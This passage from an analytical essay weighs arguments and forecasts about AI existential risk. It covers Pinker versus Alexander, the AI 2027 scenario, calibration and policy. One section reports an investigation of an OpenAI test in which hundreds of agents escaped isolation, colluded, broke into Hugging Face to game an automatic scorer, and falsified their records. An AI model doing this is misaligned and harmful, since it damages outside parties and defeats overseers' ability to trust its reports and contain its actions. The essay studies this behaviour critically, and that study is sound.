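If *s* is 80%, even infinitely fast AI makes research only five times faster. Months-long experiments or a shortage of chips could account for the other 20%.

These are good reasons to doubt a sudden explosion in AI ability, but weaker reasons to doubt that AI will ever far exceed human ability. The book's argument requires only that someone eventually builds such an AI. Speed still matters, because a slow approach gives people longer to build defences and more systems to learn from. Anyone more than 90% confident in this step must be at least that confident that AI will gain a large lead over humans and every other AI system they can still trust, and that it will obtain the physical means to use that lead.

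### Whether people can learn before the critical attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but they cannot retrieve the probe if something breaks in space. Similarly, developers can test weaker systems safely, but their methods then have to work on the first system able to kill everyone. Conditions will have changed by then, because a system that could defeat humanity may behave differently from one that could not.

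In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano agreed that humanity has to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he rejected the idea that people can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then. Researchers can provoke deception in weaker models, compare remedies, and use AI to help with the work. Even so, the following year he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. He belongs to a group of critics who find the problem hard but think people may well solve it.

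His distinction makes this step depend on how quickly abilities grow. Tests on the last harmless system are informative if it closely resembles the first dangerous one, but they may be worthless if a single training run produces an enormous jump in ability. Catastrophe is nearly certain only if the lessons fail to carry over and governments and companies ignore whatever warnings they get. Soares expects them to waste the warnings, but that is a political forecast, and understanding neural networks gives him no special advantage in making it.

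### Pinker against Alexander

Many of the same questions came up in a public quarrel in 2026. On 20 September, Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", including one in which an AI turns human bodies into raw material for paperclips.

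Neither Alexander nor Pinker believes in near-certain doom. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, cites figures from Alexander that put the chance of human extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire on the exchange, says both men consider AI dangerous and want it regulated but not banned. They disagree about whether extinction is a realistic possibility.

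Pinker first objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human level. He added that abilities tend to rise together. People who do well on one mental test usually do well on others, researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates, and the AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets.

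Alexander then reviewed Pinker's record. He dates Pinker's first doubts about further progress to 2019, around the release of GPT-2. In 2022 the best models could not reliably add one trophy to two, and Pinker guessed that larger ones would keep making such mistakes. In 2023 he pointed out that AI could not work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that it would "improve exponentially". GPT-4 could add the trophies easily. An OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

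This poor record should lower anyone's trust in Pinker's sense of what AI will soon be unable to do. The superforecasters made the same kind of mistake. But the record does not settle his broader point about knowledge, which is that even a very clever system may have to run experiments to learn how a new virus spreads or whether a new factory works, and experiments take time and equipment. Alexander says that his argument requires only that AI pass human intelligence at some point. That is enough to show that the question is serious, but to conclude that AI will cause extinction, he also needs the steps about aims and about winning, and Pinker has other objections to those.

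**Motives.** In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker argued that fear of AI confuses intelligence with a desire for dominance. In his view, evolution gave humans that desire, and engineers have no reason to build it into machines. He was still raising the question in November 2026, when Shermer interviewed him about whether greater intelligence brings a wish for power (*AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, 2026). Robbins reports Alexander's view that a machine can acquire goals its builders never intended, and could then seek power as a means to those goals rather than for its own sake.

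Pinker also argued in 2018 that the scenarios are self-refuting. In his view, they assume that people are brilliant enough to create an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and that the machine is a genius but misunderstands simple instructions. This argument works well against the crudest form of the paperclip story. The usual reply is that a superintelligence would understand what people meant but would not necessarily act on it.

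Pinker regards AI's dependence on people, who make its chips and generate its electricity, as insurance against an apocalypse. Robbins writes that Alexander expects people to hand control of those things to AI. Both could be right, but about different periods. An AI that killed its suppliers today would soon stop running. That protection would shrink as companies put machines in charge of mines, factories and power stations, so an AI that planned ahead would have a reason to wait.

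In a comment that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker had already criticized the method of people worried about AI, accusing them of "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". This is a serious objection to near certainty, which needs every assumption to be almost beyond doubt. It is a weaker objection to Alexander's estimate, because someone who gives each of five successive steps a 75% chance doubts all five and still arrives at about 24%, close to his figure.

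### The story in AI 2027

Pinker opened his November essay by discussing *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander wrote with Kokotajlo, Lifland and others. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its own AI to speed up AI research. By late 2027 its newest system is far better than any human researcher, and staff find signs that it is pursuing its own aims.

From there the story has two endings. In the "slowdown" ending the company switches to systems whose reasoning people can follow, and a small group of Americans keeps control. In the "race" ending the company carries on because a Chinese rival is close behind. The American and Chinese systems later reach an understanding and create a joint successor, Consensus-1. Under it the economy booms, most diseases are cured, poverty ends and, Pinker notes, an American share index reaches twenty times its present value. In mid-2030 Consensus-1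 finds humans in its way, kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

Pinker treats this forecast as an embarrassment to its authors. He notes that Alexander has given no date for extinction, then adds that the authors' most likely year was 2027, "about six weeks from now". But 2027 was their most likely year for superintelligence, and even in the worse ending the extermination comes in 2030. A reader who missed this would expect the scenario to be proved wrong within weeks.

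His doubts about the plot are better founded. Each added detail makes a story less likely, and the race ending has many, from the treaty between machines to the drones, so the probability of that exact sequence is tiny. This hardly affects Alexander's estimate of 20% to 33%, which covers every way AI might cause extinction. The scenario usefully illustrates how the steps could fit together, and its dates for AI progress have held up fairly well. Its ending has no comparable support, because nothing that happened in 2025 or 2026 tested whether an AI would let humans prosper for years and then kill them.

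### The break-in at Hugging Face

Some of the earlier steps have been tested. In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of a large number of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety group.

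OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed and were looking for a way to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Some also falsified parts of their own records, apparently to fool the scorer rather than the staff.

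This is good evidence that training does not reliably give systems the aims their makers intend. The instructions specified which method to use, but a great many of the agents put a passing score first. This also answers Pinker's point about motives, because nobody had given these systems an urge to dominate, yet to pass a test they sought access, recruited one another and hid what they had done.

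The agents also broke into a company to get round a scorer that they wrongly believed would read their records and disqualify cheats. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI was using no such scorer, and the agents already had answers that would have earned full marks. Hundreds of systems were therefore both brilliant and badly mistaken about their situation, a combination that Pinker finds absurd.

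The break-in is much weaker evidence about the later steps. The agents' aim was narrow, and there is no sign that it included harming people or continuing to run after the task ended. Something outside their control seems to have stopped most of the agents, and Hugging Face locked out the rest. OpenAI, Hugging Face and the investigators could then study the failure, which is the kind of learning Christiano had in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the agents barely tried to deceive humans, so people have yet to face a system that seriously tries to.

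Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that the failed precautions were ordinary, and that better versions might have prevented the attack. That is plausible, but a leading company did not have those better versions in place. The investigators did not examine how training produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues also relied on AI to read most of the records, and warn that it made mistakes.

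### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The evidence on AI self-improvement is mixed, even within one company. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. Decrypt, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), reported that humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed its latest model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. But The News International then reported, in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a DeepMind leader, had said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

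Thorstad's bottleneck formula shows how AI could write most of the code and still speed up research only slightly. Suppose research consisted entirely of coding, and the changes that needed a human went no faster than before. Making the other 12% of changes instantaneous would speed up the work by only 14%. The real effect is probably larger, since AI also helps with changes that people steer. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, which suggests the effect can be considerably larger.

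Kavukcuoglu may have meant something broader than the October report measured, or AI's contribution may have grown in the weeks between. A company also has reasons to sound cautious in a technical report and confident in an interview. On balance, the evidence supports some acceleration but not the runaway growth that Thorstad doubts. Doubling the pace would not by itself produce the single enormous jump that would make earlier tests useless.

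### Where the two sides part company

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of such disputes in what guests said about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. They used AI models to identify each conclusion and its premises, including those the speaker left unstated. They then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other speakers. The two conclusions were incompatible in 82% of about 9,200 pairs.

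For these pairs, the team looked for root disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled everything else. The team compared these disagreements with how common each type of premise was in the arguments.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causes (what leads to what) | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
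| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Two-thirds of the root disagreements were about causes or forecasts. Speakers spent much of their time on present facts but seldom disagreed about them, and they rarely disagreed about what would be desirable. The Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration between sceptics and concerned participants had suggested a similar pattern after eight weeks.

These people were all guests on one podcast, and the study does not assess whether their arguments are sound. AI models did nearly all the sorting. Two human reviewers checked the models' extraction of 200 arguments and had no reservations about 196, but classifying a disagreement takes more judgement than extracting a premise.

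The team illustrates such a disagreement by comparing LeCun and Yampolskiy. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with countermeasures keeping pace. For instance, he thinks personal AI assistants will block manipulation by hostile AI much as filters block spam. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine, since it would require the most complex software ever made to run for a century or more without a single bug. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but they differ over whether abilities will arrive slowly enough for safety work and whether people could recover from a failure.

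The July break-in counts against LeCun's suggestion that AI systems could police one another. Over 90% of the agents active on the message board during the attack joined in, and nearly all the agents involved were copies of one research model. Copies of the same model may share its faults, which makes them unreliable checks on each other. Independent systems from different developers might do better.

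If Yampolskiy's argument succeeds, it shows that nobody can guarantee safety forever, but his 99.99% estimate does not follow from that. Nobody can guarantee that an airliner will never crash, but the risk is low enough that people still fly. At a steady risk of 1% a year, the cumulative risk would take more than 900 years to reach 99.99%, and people who see his figure in the news probably assume a much shorter period.

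### Serious risk or near certainty

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates claims about the direction of AI from claims about its speed and scale. The events of 2026 mostly support the claims about direction. AI systems have become more capable, they sometimes pursue aims their makers did not intend, and they have begun to help build their successors. Confidence above 90% in catastrophe also requires three claims about scale that remain untested: that the unintended aims of a superintelligence would leave no place for people, that it would win, and that people would learn too little from earlier failures or learn it too late. To pass 90% on these three alone, someone would have to give each about 97%. Neither the book nor the evidence since then justifies that much confidence.

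Confident dismissal is only slightly easier to defend. A sceptic can reach 1% by giving each of those three claims about a 21% chance, which requires far less certainty than Yudkowsky and Soares need. But that 1% covers only one route to catastrophe. For the overall risk to be below 1%, catastrophe from misuse or a gradual loss of control must also be very unlikely. The sceptics' best arguments, about slow diffusion, bottlenecks and human control of infrastructure, mostly show that people would have time to act, but not that they would use it. It is still reasonable to conclude that superintelligence would carry a serious risk of existential catastrophe, though the evidence does not show whether that risk is nearer 5% or 50%.

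## Why forecasts are stated too confidently

Raising an estimate of catastrophe from 5% to 95% takes a great deal of evidence. Going from 5% (odds of 1 to 19) to 95% (odds of 19 to 1) multiplies the odds by 19 × 19, or 361, so the evidence must be 361 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. If the break-in at Hugging Face was three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, it would triple the odds and raise a 5% estimate to about 14%. A forecaster would need six independent pieces of evidence that strong to pass 95%.

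The logarithmic score penalizes misplaced confidence. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, and a lower score is better. A wrong forecast of 99% scores 4.6, a wrong 50% scores 0.7, and a correct 99% scores 0.01. Saying 99% instead of 50% lowers a forecaster's score by 0.7 if she is right and raises it by 3.9 if she is wrong, so it improves her average score only if she is right more than about 85% of the time. The penalty has no upper limit. A wrong 99.99% scores 9.2, and a wrong 100% scores infinity.

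People who make forecasts about AI often take this gamble. In late 2024 Carlini (2025), an AI researcher, asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. When the answer was a quantity, he asked for a range that they were 90% sure contained it. One question asked how well AI would rank against other contestants in a programming competition. The ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half of them can be right, whatever happens, although anyone could have guaranteed a correct answer by giving "0% to 100%". Carlini saw similar overconfidence on every question, both from readers who expected AI to put everyone out of work and from those who thought AI was a fad. His readers were volunteers answering questions about the near future, so the size of their errors can't be applied to forecasts of extinction, but it would be surprising if people judged their own ignorance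 better on a harder question.

### Eight reasons estimates vary

In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal suggests reasons why people's estimates can differ by factors of thousands or millions, and calls them guesses. Only some of the reasons are supported by measurements.

| Reason | How it distorts an estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
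| Made-up numbers | People give a figure with little to base it on | Unavoidable for extinction; effect not measured |
| Uninformative data | Records of small disasters do not extend to extinction | A worked example about terrorism |
| No natural limits | Nothing stops an answer from being wrong a millionfold | Consistent with the spread of tournament answers |
| Anchoring | The wording or an earlier number pulls the answer towards it | Measured, but in the general public |
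| "Humility bias" | People avoid very low figures in order to sound modest | An invented example |
| Many-step reasoning | Errors multiply | Mathematics, and one election forecast |
| Other biases | Easily remembered dangers seem likelier, for instance | Measured on other subjects |
| Groupthink | Later estimates cluster around an early one | An invented example |

These reasons explain the spread in estimates better than they explain each forecaster's confidence. But a forecaster who knows that well-informed people's estimates differ by a factor of a thousand has little excuse for being confident.

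The terrorism example uses unusually good data. Researchers had catalogued more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years, and their death tolls followed a regular curve. Extending the curve to the whole human race gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction within 50 years, a figure that titotal advises against taking seriously. The recorded attacks cover a thousandfold range of deaths, and the extension covers a further ten-millionfold range. If the curve bent down only slightly, the estimate would be at least a thousand times lower. A similar curve for AI would be based on far fewer deaths, and would describe today's systems instead of superintelligence.

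The Forecasting Research Institute measured anchoring in the college graduates whose estimates fell so far after they read about deaths by lightning. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 2% for the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100. When asked to complete the phrase "1 in X", they gave a median of 1 in 30 million. At least one of those answers is wrong by several orders of magnitude, but the experiment cannot show which. Reading about lightning may have lowered the second answer, and titotal points out that the percentage format may also have raised the first, because people rarely use percentages below 1% in ordinary life. Nearly all published estimates of AI risk are percentages, so the same effect could have raised them too.

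### Who makes the estimates

People who already fear AI are the most likely to take up work on its dangers, which probably explains some of the gap between safety leaders and other researchers. Field asked respondents to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. Selection may also raise the industry average, since people who find the warnings silly have less reason to avoid jobs building AI. The safety group had at most about ten people, most of whom Field reached through an AI safety fellowship. Surveying people before they enter the field and again some years later could separate the effect of selection from the effect of what they learn on the job.

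Selection into a field leads to overconfidence when people mistake their colleagues' agreement for confirmation. Suppose 1,000 people estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, 900 settle on 2% and 100 on 30%, and only those 100 change careers to work on the problem. Everyone in the new field will then agree on 30%, and a newcomer could easily mistake that agreement for a finding.

Members of a small community may also copy one another. In titotal's invented example, an influential thinker gives an offhand estimate of 5% in a report, a few readers defer to it, and others defer to them, until 5% becomes the moderate position. The *Database of existential risk estimates*, a collection of published figures, also warns of this problem, which it calls "information cascades". Its compiler admits having made strategic decisions without first gathering a wide range of estimates.

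Even sensible deference can distort an average of forecasts. Hinton lowered his estimate to allow for other people's opinions, so anyone who averages his lower figure with theirs counts their opinions twice. He largely avoided this problem by also giving his own unadjusted impression, which few forecasters do.

There is little direct evidence of how common copying is, but the wide spread of answers in the 2022 tournament counts against the idea that everybody does it. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) converted participants' answers to a yearly risk of extinction from AI. Excluding answers of zero, the 95th percentile estimate was about 489,000 times the 5th percentile estimate. If copying matters, it must happen mostly within small groups.

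### Vivid stories and single models

Each added detail makes a story about AI killing everyone less likely, but it can also make the story feel more likely, because a detailed story is easier to picture. This may be why AI Impacts' survey respondents gave extinction through loss of control a higher probability than extinction from AI of any kind. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an essay in Palladium, Ben Landau-Taylor argues that writers first establish that a catastrophe is possible and then describe it happening within a decade or two, without ever justifying the step from "possible" to "soon".

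Imagination can also mislead people into underestimating a threat. One bias titotal lists is a tendency to expect the future to resemble the present, which leads people to ignore the threat of natural disasters. Nobody has seen a machine take over a country, so readers who try to recall a similar event will think of films.

Trusting a single model is a more technical mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, were concerned with tiny risks, such as the chance that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. They argued that an expert who calculates such a probability has only calculated it on the assumption that the argument is sound. The full probability is

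P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A),

where X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening anyway in that case, the overall risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

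A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is a low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, and studies suggesting that hospitals get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. All of these fields have theories that are better tested than any theory of superintelligence.

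The same formula applies to very high estimates. Suppose a forecaster has an argument that makes doom certain if it is sound, but would put the risk at 20% if it is flawed. If there is a 10% chance of a flaw, her estimate should be 92%. She could justify 99.99% only if the chance of a flaw were no more than one in 8,000.

Moderate estimates need less correction than extreme ones for the chance that the argument behind them is flawed. If a forecaster says 10% and the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, the correction is negligible. But arguments about superintelligence are much more likely than that to be flawed, so even a moderate estimate depends on the risk the forecaster assumes if her argument is wrong. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion helps, because both would have to be wrong for the conclusion to lose its support.

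One careful forecast shows how much a single input can matter. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a long analysis of when AI would transform the world, based on how much computing power its training would need. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she came close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. Her forecast went wrong largely because of her assumption about algorithmic progress, the rate at which researchers find ways to train AI more efficiently. By one estimate, computing power for training has grown 3.6-fold a year and algorithms have become 3.0 times as efficient each year, so effective computing power has grown almost elevenfold a year. At that rate a billionfold increase takes about nine years, but someone who left out algorithms would expect it to take 16. Cotra's mistake made powerful AI look further away than it was, so relying on one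 model can make people too complacent as well as too alarmed.

### Rewards for strong claims

People who forecast an AI catastrophe don't get the quick feedback that weather forecasters do, so a bad habit can last a whole career. Landau-Taylor notes that careful writers present their worst fears only as possible scenarios, which nobody can ever prove wrong, and that Yudkowsky deliberately gives no dates.

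Forecasters do get feedback about AI's abilities, but it may teach them less than they think. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, argues that scenarios such as *AI 2027* draw on conversations with engineers and speeches by executives, so they describe what companies with trillions of dollars intend to build. He calls them "design documents, not forecasts". If he is right, forecasters who correctly predict next year's models are partly relying on knowledge of a company's plans, and their success gives them no special insight into whether those models will kill anyone. He still thinks the companies' wishes should frighten people. But his account leaves out the difficulty of judging which plans will succeed. Companies also announce plans that fail, and most of the forecasters who underestimated AI progress could have read the same speeches.

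Forecasters may also gain attention, status or money from sounding certain. Andrew Ng, an AI scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, gave the most detailed version of this argument in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. He wrote that companies training large models have urged governments to put heavy burdens on their competitors, including those who release models openly. He also wrote that some entrepreneurs use the supposed danger to attract investors, on the theory that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. In his view, warnings are an easy way to get publicity, and they let companies and legislators present themselves as protecting people from the danger. New safety laws would also create customers for businesses that help others comply, and Ng accused a prominent backer of a Californian AI safety bill of having such a conflict of interest.

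Ng then described how a person's warnings might escalate. Someone makes a mild warning, receives praise, and makes a stronger one. After a few such steps, the person keeps going out of a wish to stay consistent with earlier statements. Ng says he has watched this happen, but he gives no names or numbers, and nobody seems to have measured how often it does. Researchers could try to measure it by following what the same people said over several years and comparing those whose first warnings drew attention with those whose warnings went unnoticed.

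People who work at AI companies can have incentives both to overstate and to understate the risk. Critics called Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "fear marketing" because it came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. But Axios reports that he also said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, a statement that could discourage investors.

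Ng himself warns that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and he thinks arguments about substance should carry the most weight. Someone's motive affects how much we should trust their word, but it does not make their claim false. Suppose you put the chance of a serious danger at 10%, and an expert then warns you about it. If the expert would give that warning 80% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it is not, your estimate should rise to about 31%. If the expert profits from fear and would give the warning 80% of the time in either case, your estimate should stay at 10%.

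Any evidence an expert offers can also be judged separately from the expert's word. Outsiders could read the records of the Hugging Face break-in regardless of what OpenAI stood to gain or lose from them.

### Overconfident dismissals

In the 2022 tournament, seven of the 163 people who estimated the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 answered exactly zero. Six of the seven were superforecasters, according to Grilo. Five superforecasters also gave zero for extinction from any cause, which would rule out even an asteroid impact. No evidence could change such an answer, because zero odds multiplied by any number are still zero. Grilo supposes these people meant "astronomically low", which is probably right, but an astronomically low estimate can also be too confident. One forecaster's lowest non-zero answer comes to about one in 100 billion by 2100. If that forecaster's reasoning had even a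 one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk in that case was also one in a thousand, the estimate should have been about 100,000 times higher.

The best defence of very low estimates is titotal's argument about "humility bias", which means giving an unlikely event too high a probability because a lower number would seem arrogant. In titotal's example, an invented friend called Ed, who knows nothing about supervolcanoes, gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's is about 700 times too high. People can know very little about an event and still be right to feel sure that it won't happen. That confidence is easiest to justify when a long record shows that such events are rare, as geologists have for eruptions. There is no such record for machines more intelligent than people, so a very low estimate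 has to rest on an argument, which may be wrong.

Yann LeCun's comparison of AI with asteroids leaves too little room for the chance that his reasoning is wrong. He has called the idea of existential risk from AI "preposterous", according to TIME. While he worked at Meta, TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* reported that he put the risk below 0.01%, or less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity. The asteroid comparison is a much stronger claim than the percentage. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate of about one in a billion a year for a large asteroid impact, or one in 10 million over a century, which is a thousandth of 0.01%. To put the risk from AI that low while allowing a 1% chance that his reasoning is wrong, LeCun would have to think the risk was below one in 100,000 even if his reasoning was wrong. Astronomers can base their figure on orbits and past impacts,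 but LeCun has no comparable evidence for his.

The same article gave Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.999999%, which leaves humanity a one-in-100-million chance. Both men claim a reliability that nobody has shown on any question about AI. LeCun's 2026 claim that catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust is far easier to defend, because someone who thought a nuclear holocaust had a 5% chance this century could agree with it and still put the risk from AI at 1%.

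Reassurance can be profitable too. After LeCun dismissed the threat while at Meta, a PC Gamer writer said this was the attitude to expect from a company with so much at stake in AI. LeCun has since left to found AMI Labs, according to Axios, and he still considers the risk low. That suggests Meta's interests don't fully explain his view, though he still has an AI company to promote. Ng's company teaches people to use AI, and he calls himself "strongly pro the AI community". None of this makes either man wrong, just as wanting to sell shares would not make Hubinger wrong.

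### Earlier predictions of disaster

James Lewis went further than LeCun in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He called the existential threat from AI "nonsense with no basis in fact", and his main evidence was that earlier panics had all proved wrong. Having decided the warnings were false, he spent most of the essay on why people make them.

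Forecasters can be too confident when they trust a single model. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes one of many failed forecasts. The scientists fitted a curve to the growth of the world's population, and the curve reached infinity on that date, which passed last month. The curve fitted the past well but could not allow for people choosing to have fewer children.

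The most famous mistake of this kind was made by Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that mass starvation would come in the 1970s. The world's population has more than doubled since then, and food is more plentiful. His confidence also shaped what he recommended. He wanted to press India into sterilising men who he thought had enough children, with American helicopters and surgical instruments to help. In *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, Demsas (2026) criticises a scientific journal for praising him as a "visionary" without mentioning this proposal. Warnings do not deserve much credit for preventing the famine he expected, because plant breeders had been developing better wheat for decades before his book.

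*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is a less clear failure. It used a computer model called World3 to explore what would happen if population, industry and pollution kept growing. Recht thinks the charts gave Ehrlich's rough sums a false air of scientific rigour, and Landau-Taylor points out that metals and fuels have since become more abundant. But the book offered scenarios, and it projected that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, by 2072, if nothing changed. Some things did change. Landau-Taylor credits industry with cleaning up the air and rivers, but also writes that most wealthy countries made the improvements compulsory during the 1970s. Companies have also replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. In those cases, people acted on a warning and reduced the danger.

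A warning that works can look like a false alarm, which makes warnings about the year 2000 computer bug hard to judge. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and would have confused 2000 with 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little failed when the date changed. Critics point out that countries that spent much less also had few failures. Those countries may have relied less on computers, or benefited from software that others had repaired. Nobody knows how much damage the bug would have done if everyone had ignored it.

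Other forecasters identified a real danger but overstated its size. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin said that bombing would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Bombers did destroy cities, and the war killed about 7% of Europe's people, but civilisation survived. Even so, anyone who had dismissed his warning as alarmist would have been badly unprepared.

Lewis's own examples support his case less than he suggests. He counts a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people as a failure because COVID-19 killed 7 million, but that figure includes only confirmed deaths. Estimates that include unrecorded deaths are much higher. Even on the lower figure, the forecaster had warned of a deadly pandemic just before one arrived. Lewis also accepts that nuclear war posed a real existential threat, and that countries reduced it by dismantling weapons.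 Fear of at least one technology was therefore justified, and people reduced the danger because they took that fear seriously.

A list of failed warnings is not enough to give a probability. It leaves out dangers that people took too lightly, such as tobacco and leaded petrol, and even if every past warning had been false, that would not justify a figure near zero. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of something that has never happened in *n* attempts as 1 / (*n* + 2), so after 20 false alarms, the chance that the next one is real would be about 4.5%. Counting every religious prophecy would make this figure much smaller, and counting only warnings from the people building a technology might make it larger, so the estimate depends heavily on which cases someone counts as similar.

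The record of extinction predictions is also one-sided, because nobody would be alive to look back on a correct one. It will contain only failures, however great the danger was. Humanity's long survival is good evidence that natural extinction risks are low, but weak evidence about a technology that no earlier generation had. This argument does not excuse Ehrlich's predictions of famine, because plenty of people would have survived the famines to record them. Landau-Taylor scorns most predictions of doom but still concludes that people should judge each one on its technical merits.

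## Whether governments should act on such probabilities

A forecaster's overconfidence does little harm until a government acts on it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argued that governments should not act on forecasts of extinction from AI. They did not object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, and they thought companies might find them helpful. But a government that restricts AI because of a probability has to explain where the probability came from, and they did not think anyone could do this.

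### Three possible grounds for a number

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, a tested theory, or her own judgement. Car insurers use past cases when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and their estimate might shift by 20% depending on which drivers they count as similar. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of other animals, the industrial revolution, and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps to predict whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

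A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid causing a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help researchers estimate how big an impact it would take to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. AI forecasters have no comparable theory. Some have compared the computing power AI needs with what the human brain uses, but this comparison relies on much shakier assumptions and does not address whether people would lose control of AI.

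These probabilities have to come from judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

Track records cannot show which group to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, so she exaggerates a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Someone would need about 100 million forecasts from each to be 95% sure of telling them apart by their logarithmic scores, or about a trillion using Brier scores. Errors in the other direction are also hard to detect. A forecaster who rounded every one-in-a-million risk down to zero would get an infinitely bad logarithmic score only if one of those events happened,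 which it might well not do during her career.

The last part of the argument is about legitimacy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download would burden everyone who wants to use them. They conclude that people who want restrictions must prove their case, and they therefore leave aside reasons the forecasts might be too low.

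This principle is attractive, but it protects people from risks imposed by others as well as from restrictions. If a company builds a system that might kill everyone, it imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and many of them could reasonably object too. A government therefore has to justify allowing such a system as well as forbidding it.

### What inaction assumes

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, defended the use of numbers. She argued that phrases such as "very unlikely" are forecasts too, but that it is hard to hold anyone to them.

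One of her examples unintentionally shows that putting a number on a risk lets people find mistakes they couldn't find if it were only called tiny. Her imagined sceptic puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if a cyberattack using AI shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic also thinks there is a 1% chance of such an attack. These figures contradict one another, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk alone amounts to one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's stated estimate.

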